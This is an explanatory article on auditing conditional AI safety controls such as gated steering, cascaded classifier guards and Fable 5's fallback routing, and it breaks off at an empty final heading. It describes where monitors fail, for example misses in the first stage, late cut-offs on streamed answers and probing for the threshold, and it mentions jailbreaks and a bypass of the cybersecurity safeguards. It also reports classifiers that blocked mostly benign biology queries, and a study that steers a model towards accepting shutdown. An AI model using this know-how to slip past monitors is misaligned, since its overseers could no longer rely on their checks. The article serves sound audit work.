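# Auditing AI safety controls that act differently on different inputs

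## Safety controls that act on some inputs and not on others

A conditional control is a safety measure on an AI model that acts only on some inputs, or acts more strongly on some than on others. Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has several. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen each conversation for a few high-risk subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 answers a request to plan a holiday, but if a user of Anthropic's own apps asks it to write an attack on a piece of software, an older, less capable model answers instead and the app shows a notice of the switch.

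Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release, also covers Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Fable 5 but lacks the safeguards on those subjects, and only vetted partners can use it. Anyone auditing a conditional control has to distinguish the bare model, which has no conditional controls, from the served system, which is the model together with all the controls that a user's request passes through. Mythos 5 is close to the bare model, while Fable 5 customers use the served system. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they do. An average of the two scores would not describe the performance a user gets in either case.

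### The served system as a rule

A gate computes a score g(x) for the input x, and the system compares that score with a threshold t. Below the threshold the user gets the bare model's answer, M(x). At or above it the gate fires and the user gets the result of the intervention, I(x), which may be a refusal, an answer from a different model, or an answer that the same model produces after a change to its internal state. Writing S for the served system:

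$$S(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } g(x) < t \\ I(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge t \end{cases}$$

The input x can include more than the user's message. Many gates rescore the conversation as the model writes, so x grows with every word. A gate may therefore leave the bare model's answer unchanged at first and then stop it halfway.

Some controls replace the switch with a dial. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Their gate gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a strength h between 0 and 1, and the system mixes the original activation a with an altered version T(a):

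$$a' = (1-h)\,a + h\,T(a)$$

A token gets the full intervention at h = 1, almost none near h = 0, and part of it at values in between, where the gate's classification is uncertain. *GAPS* (2026) describes a finer version in which gates also select the individual neurons to alter at each step of the answer.

Uniform measures have no gate, so they act on every input. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, changes the weights that process every input. Always-on steering adds a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations, to everything the model processes. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this made a model refuse a harmless request. A small chat model with an added refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro. With a gate in front of the same vector,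 the model answered, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country, and it still refused to write a story romanticising suicide.

A model fine-tuned to refuse also treats different inputs differently, but it has no separate gate. An auditor therefore can't read a score, change a threshold, or compare the model's behavior with the gate on and off. A conditional control allows all three, which makes it easier to audit. However, it does nothing on most inputs, so ordinary samples of traffic rarely trigger it. If a gate fires on 0.05% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 61% chance of never triggering it, in which case the audit measures only the model without the control.

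Conditional controls come in three main families. Gated steering alters a model's activations only when they match a pattern, as in the euro example. Classifier guards are separate models or probes that score requests or answers. When they flag one, they trigger either a refusal or a fallback, which sends the request to a different, usually less capable model. Dynamic guards also score text, but they read their policy at run time, so deployers can change the rules without retraining.

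Fable 5's classifiers and Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers belong to the second family. Gated steering has mostly stayed in research papers, but a short-lived safeguard on Fable 5 included steering vectors among its methods. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

A dynamic guard's score depends on a policy p as well as the input x, so g(x) becomes g(x, p). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given its policy directly but infers one from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's guard takes the written policy together with the content, so a games forum could have it flag posts about cheating. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) cite Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot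 offered by mistake. The usual fixed lists of categories leave out this kind of harm. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets an operator set both the unsafe categories and the threshold for each request. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) argue that users, organisations and regulators increasingly specify safety policies at the moment of use.

### Errors and thresholds

A false positive is a harmless input that the gate fires on, and a false negative is a harmful input that it misses. Lowering the threshold makes the gate catch more harmful inputs but also fire on more harmless ones.

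*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between catching harmful requests and flagging harmless ones. It tests a gate, a small classifier that reads a model's activations for signs of hacking, on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. At the higher of two thresholds, the gate caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At the lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of error is and on how many harmless requests arrive for every harmful one.

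Developers can calibrate a classifier by starting from the rate of refusals they will accept or from the harm they are unwilling to risk. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the guarded models held up under attack. Anthropic started from the harm for Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably benign but that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through.

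In biology, the margin was at first so wide that the classifiers blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, produced new training data and retrained it. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier. The announcement is less specific about harmful queries, on which the new classifier would "still generally trigger".

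### Why most alarms are false

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a gate's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that the gate fires on 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones. In ten million exchanges, it would fire on 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

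In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), d the share of harmful ones that the gate catches and f the share of harmless ones on which it fires, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{gate fires}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Both error rates are realistic, though they come from different systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a guarded model refused over 95% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts (inputs designed to get past its safeguards). That figure is for the whole served system, and the model alone blocked 14% of the attempts. The 0.05% is the share of queries that a later system flagged when Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic for a month.

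The 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and it does most of the work. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to defences against fraud, points out that base rates are rarely known precisely and recommends reporting results across a plausible range. Here is the range for the gate above, over ten million exchanges:

| Harmful exchanges | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
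|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | about 5,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 or 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

The gate is identical in every row.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day, twenty of them traces of an attack. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every trace. The false-alarm rate matters most because it applies to the harmless records, which are nearly all of the total. In the ten-million example, catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 3.7%.

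Axelsson worried that the person receiving the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Biologists whose routine questions fell inside Fable 5's safety margin were in much the same position as the people whose legitimate activity set off those alerts.

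A conditional control often intervenes automatically when its gate fires, with no one reviewing the alarm first. A 2% hit rate then means that about 53 harmless exchanges suffer the intervention for each harmful one the gate catches. How bad that is depends on the intervention. If firing only sends the exchange to a slower and more careful classifier, a false alarm uses a little extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues built a system like this, in which a lightweight first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. A weaker answer to a homework question also does little harm, but banning someone's account because of one such alarm would be hard to defend. A developer can also build the base rate into the gate, and *GAPS* suggests making its gate more conservative where most inputs are likely to be benign.

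Overall accuracy hides all of this. The gate in the example classifies 99.95% of exchanges correctly. A gate that never fired would score 99.999%.

### What an audit must establish

There are four things to establish, and a good result on one says little about the others.

1. **The gate fires where it should.** Testing this takes harmful inputs in quantity. They are rare in live traffic, so somebody has to collect, write or generate them.

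2. **The intervention works when the gate fires.** A steering vector applied too weakly may do nothing, and one applied too strongly can make the text incoherent, as Lee and colleagues note. A fallback protects people only as far as the second model is unable to do the harmful task. One gate may also have several interventions behind it. When a Fable 5 classifier fires, Anthropic's apps switch models, whereas the company's main programming interface by default blocks the request and returns a reason.

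3. **Behaviour elsewhere is unchanged.** A plain switch guarantees this below the threshold, which leaves the false positives to count. A dial guarantees nothing of the kind. The basic gate that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use never outputs an exact zero, so every token gets at least a slight push, and somebody has to measure whether the pushes add up. Their method includes a "control set" of neutral inputs on which the model should behave as before.

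4. **All of this holds beyond the test set.** Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that the gate flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in one collection. With the same settings it flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in their main test set, 5.7% of the harmless security requests, and 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. That is a tenfold spread with no change to the gate, only to the input distribution, the mix of inputs a system receives. Dynamic guards widen the problem, since a result under one policy need not hold under the next, and attackers go looking for inputs that no tester thought of.

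People who build guards and benchmarks tend to favour testing a planned range of inputs. Hoover and colleagues, for example, built their test set by combining 12 categories of business impact with 16 failure modes. Companies worried about catastrophic misuse, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Researchers who study model internals, along with many designers of gated steering, favour inspecting the gate itself, reading its scores and the activations behind them to learn what makes it fire.

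## How the gates work

### One vector to detect, another to act

Researchers who propose new forms of gated steering usually compare them with Conditional Activation Steering, which is also the easiest design to follow. It uses two vectors, a behaviour vector and a condition vector. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector that pushes the model towards refusing. The gate uses the condition vector only to recognise a kind of prompt, by comparing the model's activations with it.

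Lee and colleagues made both vectors from contrasting examples. For the behaviour vector, they took 100 everyday instructions and attached the opening words of typical refusals ("Sorry I can't") and of compliant replies ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. For a condition vector representing "harmful", they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each with a random harmless instruction. They ran the prompts through the model they wanted to steer, averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the averages differ most. They repeated this at every layer, meaning each successive stage of the model's computation.

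Harmfulness may not be the main difference between the two sets of prompts. The paper's sample harmful prompts are requests for insults, several with a personal backstory, and the harmless ones read like textbook exercises. A direction that separated chatty prompts from exercises would have sorted those samples just as well. Lee and colleagues also warn that averaging over all tokens could introduce a bias from prompt length. In a second experiment, they rewrote the same instruction for each topic, so that "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist", which removes much of the difference in style. An auditor can find out what a given condition vector detects by testing it on harmful prompts written like exercises and harmless ones written like complaints.

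When a prompt arrives, the gate takes the activation h at a chosen layer and projects it onto the condition vector c. It then computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, the system adds the behaviour vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha\, v, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

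$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity simplifies to |c·h| / (|c||h|). It is 1 when the activation h lies along the line of c and 0 when h is at right angles to it. Reversing the direction of h doesn't change the similarity. The published code also passes the projection through a squashing function, tanh, to make the gate more predictable.

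The remaining settings are the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate fires above or below it. Lee and colleagues try combinations of these over the first half of the model's layers and keep the one that best separates the training prompts. For the chat model Zephyr Beta, the gate fires when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558. For another, Hermes 2 Pro, it fires when the similarity at layer 7 is *below* 0.048, so a weak match with the "harmful" vector marks a prompt as harmful. A prompt unlike anything in either training set might also match weakly, so a gate set up this way needs tests on odd but harmless inputs, such as computer logs or text in rare languages.

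The search ranks settings by their F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of harmful prompts caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, and half of the training prompts were harmful. Suppose one setting catches 90% of harmful prompts and fires on 5% of harmless ones, while a stricter setting catches 70% and fires on 0.1%. On the training set, the looser setting has the higher F1, 0.92 compared with 0.82. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the stricter setting has the higher F1, 0.52 compared with 0.03. So an auditor should ask what mix of prompts the developer used to choose the threshold, and recompute F1 for the mix the system will receive.

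This gate makes its comparison once, during the model's first pass over the prompt. If it fires, the system adds the behaviour vector at every later token of the answer. So a harmless prompt that triggers the gate gets the full intervention throughout the answer, and harmful content that appears only in the answer can't trigger it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used in training. These are the refusal rates for four of their seven models:

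| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always-on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always-on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

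The always-on columns help locate the failures. Zephyr refuses nearly every harmful prompt when the vector is always on, so most of the 11.8% it answers under the gate are prompts the gate missed. Danube answers 22.9% of harmful prompts even with the vector always on, so most of its failures come from the intervention, and a better gate would not help much. An auditor who can force a gate open can run the same comparison on any system.

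The way Lee and colleagues counted refusals could inflate the rates in all the harmful columns. They counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "violence". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and mentioned that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal. Reading a sample of the answers would show how much this affected the rates.

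Developers can also combine condition vectors into rules, such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, refuse". Reversing the comparison applies the rule to every input that doesn't match the condition, so a health assistant can refuse everything that is not about health. Restricting a model to one topic worked better when that topic was far from the others in meaning. A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Rules can also interfere with each other. When Lee and colleagues removed refusals on some topics while adding them on others, the added refusals became less effective, so testing each rule separately isn't enough.

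### Dials and finer gates

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering replaces the single yes-or-no check with a strength for each token. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues get that strength from a logistic regression at every layer they steer:

$$h_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_\ell \cdot t + b_\ell)}}$$

Here t is a token's activation at layer ℓ, and the weights θ and the offset b come from training. For toxic language, the training set was 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The regression is trained on each sentence's average activation, because the individual words that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled, but at run time it scores single tokens. It is also trained on unaltered activations, whereas in use, steering at earlier layers has already changed the activations that reach later ones. The researchers checked that the gate's confidence was well calibrated on fresh toxic text.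 They also trained a version of the gate together with the steering, so that it learned from altered activations. It did about as well as the original, so they concluded that this mismatch has little practical effect. Both checks are worth repeating on any other behaviour a deployer wants to control.

The researchers tested the gate on top of three existing steering methods. One of them, contrastive activation addition, is the standard method for always-on steering and adds the average difference between activations on wanted and unwanted examples. They allowed each method to worsen the model's prediction of ordinary text by at most 5% and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by at most 3%. Within those limits, contrastive activation addition alone cut the toxicity of a small Qwen 2.5 model's answers from 25.5% to 13.7%, and adding the gate cut it to 8.6%. On Gemma 2, contrastive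 activation addition alone cut toxicity from 18.5% to 4.5%, and adding the gate cut it to 3.5%. Conditional Activation Steering reached 11.5% and 14.1% on the same two models. On a larger Qwen model, the new gate's performance depended partly on the steering method. Toxicity was 9.8% with contrastive activation addition and 12.8% and 13.8% with the other two methods, compared with 11.1% for Conditional Activation Steering.

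A gate that scales the intervention also fails differently from one that turns it on or off. If the regression can't separate toxic from neutral activations, its outputs settle around 0.5 and every token gets about half the intervention. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the system falls back to ordinary steering. But because a failed gate still reduces toxicity, it can appear to work when an auditor tests it on toxic prompts. The auditor can detect the failure from the distribution of gate values on harmless text, which should be close to zero.

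*GAPS* adds two more gates at the level of single neurons, the individual numbers that make up an activation. The first, which is fixed in advance, keeps only neurons whose values differ reliably between wanted and unwanted examples. It measures this difference by the probability that a neuron's value on a random unwanted example exceeds its value on a random wanted one, which is 0.5 for a neuron that carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps a neuron only if this probability is below roughly 0.39 or above roughly 0.61.

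The other neuron-level gate runs at every step of the answer. For each neuron it fits one bell curve (a Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ²) to the values seen on unwanted examples and another to those seen on wanted ones. It steers the neuron only if the current value x is more probable under the unwanted curve:

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_{\text{unwanted}},\sigma^2_{\text{unwanted}})}{\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_{\text{unwanted}},\sigma^2_{\text{unwanted}}) + \mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_{\text{wanted}},\sigma^2_{\text{wanted}})} > \frac{1}{2}$$

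This rule can give odd results for extreme values, because the wider curve is always higher far from both means. Take a neuron whose unwanted values centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and whose wanted values centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −5 is far to the wanted side, yet it is more probable under the wide unwanted curve, so the gate steers. Inputs unlike the training examples are most likely to produce such values. An auditor can list the neurons whose two curves have very different widths and check how often their values fall in these ranges on ordinary traffic.

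On Gemma 3, the per-token dial alone lowered toxicity from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding the neuron gates lowered it to 0.5%. The reductions were smaller on Qwen 3, where toxicity fell from 6.4% to 4.1% with the dial and to 2.3% with both. They were also smaller when the task was to stop the model from mentioning a concept such as "baby" or "church". On Gemma, 68% of the original mentions remained with the dial and 53% with both. *GAPS* applied every method at a single layer, whereas Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues put a gate at each layer they steer, so these results may understate how well the dial can work.

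Both sets of results are also limited because the researchers tried many steering strengths for each method and reported the one with the lowest toxicity within the allowed loss of capability. A deployer has to fix the strength beforehand, so an audit should use that value.

Improvements of this kind also don't show that the gate picks the right moments, because any gate that switches steering off part of the time will do less collateral damage, even one that picks moments at random. *VERS* (2026) tests for this in a different setting, where steering makes a reasoning model spend less time doubting its own work and a gate is supposed to spare the productive doubts. It compares a gate that left 27.8% of the decision points unsteered with a version that skipped 28.2% of them at random. Accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random skipping, and the reasoning was 20.1% shorter with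 the gate and 29.5% shorter with random skipping. The gate did preserve twice as many productive doubts, but each time it fired it also let through a run of useless ones. Random skipping at a matched rate is easy to run and would make a good standard check for gated safety steering too.

### When the push goes the wrong way

A gate that fires correctly helps only if the intervention does what its designer intended on that input. For steering vectors this often fails. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the target behaviour, with and without steering. Preference here is the difference between the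 two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

$$\Delta m = \big[\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Steering raised the preference on average, but on about a third of the questions Δm was negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to produce. That share ranged from 3% in the best of the 36 sets to 50% in the worst.

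A negative Δm doesn't always change the answer, since the model may keep its choice with slightly less confidence. The experiment also used one fairly old model and only multiple-choice questions. Refusal seems to be one of the easier behaviours to steer, as the always-on vector raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 19% to 98%. Even so, an average effect alone is weak evidence of how many inputs a vector pushes the wrong way.

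Braun and colleagues found two warning signs of an unreliable steering vector that an auditor can compute from the training examples alone. A vector is the average of many differences between activations, and it works less well when those differences point in dissimilar directions or when wanted and unwanted examples don't form separate clusters along the vector. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

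*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces many of the reversals to a small part of the vector. Along some directions in activation space, tiny changes cause large, erratic swings in the model's output. These sharp directions account for only 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs in every condition tested. Removing them barely changes the vector (the cosine similarity stays above 0.974), and the trimmed vector did better at open-ended writing in all 25 conditions. An auditor therefore has to test the behaviour again whenever a steering vector is updated, even if the new vector is almost identical to the old one.

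Most methods add the steering vector at the same layer for every input, but *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer varies by input and proposes learning to predict it. Conditional Activation Steering turns steering on or off depending on the input but keeps the location fixed.

For a gated control, the chance of success on a harmful input is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{gate fires}) \times P(\text{intervention works} \mid \text{gate fires})$$

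The second factor is which inputs trigger the gate, since these aren't a random sample of all inputs. A vector that steers well on average could do badly on the prompts that trigger the gate. Auditors therefore have to measure the effect on each flagged input and report the share of inputs on which it reverses alongside the average.

One response is to check the outcome before accepting it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, did this with a very small model that had to choose between accepting a shutdown and continuing to run. If a classifier recognised a shutdown scenario and the model's answer was to continue, the system tried up to five steering strengths, weakest first. It used the first that switched the answer to accepting shutdown without moving probability onto invalid answers. If none did, it kept the original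 output. The classifier caught 75% of the shutdown scenarios in the test set and wrongly flagged eight harmless ones, but none of these false alarms changed an answer. Steering changed the answer in only 2 of 192 test scenarios, and in each of those for only one of the two option orders. The outcome check prevents harm from bad steering, but it can't make a weak steering vector more effective. It is also much easier with two fixed answers than with free text, where somebody has to define a successful change.

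### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Blocking an answer is cruder than steering but more reliable, because it leaves no text that could be faulty. An audit of a classifier guard is therefore mostly about the gate.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what a model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Language models turn the rules into synthetic conversations, and the classifiers learn from those. An error can enter at each step: the rules may leave out a case, the synthetic conversations may misrepresent a rule, or the classifier may learn the conversations badly. An auditor can tell these errors apart with access to the rules and a sample of the training data, but not from the finished classifier alone.

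The 2025 version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The output classifier could miss harmful answers because it read them without the question, and a harmful answer can look innocent on its own.

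Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the response. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the whole conversation after each batch of tokens the model writes. Testers found fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt, but the safeguard used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it and sent only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged to the larger one.

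In the final system the cheap first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model has computed anyway. At each token t it produces a score:

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

Here ψ_t is the concatenation of the activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are learned. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

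Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label covers a whole conversation while the probe has to score it word by word. Two conversations may open identically and only one may turn harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score the shared, harmless opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes. They then weight each position by how harmful the smoothed score z̄ says it is:

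$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious passage, and a large τ spreads it evenly. A harmless opening gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets heavy weight, which suits a system in which one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that needs less memory. The probe was not trained with the running average, so the alarm threshold should be calibrated using it.

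When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This makes the second stage less independent than the word "escalation" suggests. Only exchanges with a high probe score reach it, and the probe score also supplies more than half of the final score. If the alarm threshold were zero, an exchange with a probe score of 2 would raise the alarm unless the classifier scored it below about −2.4. Combining the scores is still well justified. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. But an auditor who wants to know why an innocent exchange was blocked needs both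 scores.

Errors in the other direction are harder to see. If the probe misses a harmful exchange, the larger classifier never scores it. The system as a whole can't catch more than its first stage does:

$$d_{\text{system}} = d_{\text{probe}} \times d_{\text{second stage} \,\mid\, \text{escalated}}$$

If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Testing only the second stage would overstate the system's protection, so auditors should ask for results at each stage. These should include the larger classifier's scores on a random sample of exchanges that the probe did not flag.

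During its month on live traffic, which went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system ran in shadow mode, scoring conversations without acting on them. Of the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalated, fewer than 1 in 100 ended in a flag. Here is how the final system compares with the earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
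| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final cost at about 1% extra computing when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0.

The headline drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against the original 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the same two-classifier design refused 0.073%, which is a fairer baseline and makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all queries. Nobody labelled the flagged exchanges, so the number of false positives among them is unknown, although the base-rate arithmetic suggests that they were the majority.

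An overall rate can also hide uneven treatment. The researchers calibrated their probe and their external classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, a difference that chemists and biologists would have noticed. Auditors should break down false positives by type of user and subject, with enough harmless requests in each group to measure a rate well below 1%.

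The gate's timing also matters. In the tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If a system streams its answers, a flag on the last sentence comes after the user has read everything before it, so an audit should record how much harmful text reached the user before the cut-off.

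The probe reads one model's activations, so it has to be retrained and retested whenever that model's weights change. An external classifier reads text, so it can in principle be used on a new model without changes, but it still needs retesting because the new model produces different text.

### The safety margin

Developers have to decide how suspicious a request must look before the gate fires, and there is a standard way to reason about it. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, given what the classifier can read. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

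$$q > \frac{L_{\text{block}}}{L_{\text{block}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

where L_block is the cost of blocking a harmless request and L_miss the cost of answering a harmful one. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the gate should fire on anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly everything it blocks near that line will be innocent, and the gate will be working as intended.

Anthropic's safety margin follows this reasoning, though the company describes it without numbers. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The safety margin consists of further blocked requests that are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for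 any earlier launch, accepting that it would frustrate users, so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. According to the system card, the company put robustness ahead of precision to launch sooner.

The margin can also limit the harm from jailbreaks, many of which unblock only a narrow range of behaviour. If the blocked zone extends well beyond dangerous requests, such a jailbreak may reach only harmless ones. When Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026 that Fable 5 would return to service, it placed all the jailbreaks reported until then in this minor category.

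Error counts are hard to interpret because they combine deliberate false positives, which fall inside the margin, with mistaken ones, which fall outside it. Users can't tell the two apart. Similarly, a successful jailbreak may have reached something dangerous or something trivial. An auditor therefore needs test requests with at least four labels (clearly harmless, in the margin, ambiguous and clearly harmful), and someone other than the developer should assign some of the labels. Otherwise the developer can explain away any false positive by claiming it fell inside the margin.

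The boundary also moves when a safeguard is updated. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a patch targets either missed attacks or false alarms, auditors have reason to measure the other again.

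### What happens when Fable 5's classifiers fire

Fable 5 launched with several new gates. Anthropic's system card lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), and work that would speed up frontier AI development. The current version of the last classifier replaced a different safeguard two days after launch. Fable 5 also keeps the older classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests outright. A biology question can therefore trigger either of two gates that lead to different interventions, and an audit should establish which one fired.

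The intervention depends on how the request reached the model:

| Route | What happens when a new classifier fires | Visible record |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The most recent Claude Opus model answers | A notice naming the model |
| Messages API (the interface for developers' own software), default setting | Fable 5 gives no answer | A reason for the refusal, with a category |
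| Messages API, with fallback switched on | A designated fallback model answers | A mark in the response data |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The most recent Claude Opus model answers, and the setting can't be changed | A logged event |

Developers can also write their own fallback, which might send a blocked request to any model they choose. The served system then includes code that Anthropic doesn't control, and an audit of Anthropic's part alone would miss it.

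Without access to the model's internals, outside auditors can send a batch of requests and use the visible records to count how often the gate fires and in which category. They don't see the score, so they can't tell a request that barely triggered the gate from one that triggered it by a wide margin. They can estimate the margin by adjusting a request a little at a time until the outcome changes.

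The model described as the "most recent Claude Opus model" changes over time. At launch it was Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic releases a newer Opus, every flagged request in the apps gets a different and probably more capable answer, even though the gate and Fable 5 are unchanged. Fable 5's safeguards therefore need retesting after each new Opus release, and audit results should give the versions of both the main model and the fallback model.

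### Guards that read their rules at run time

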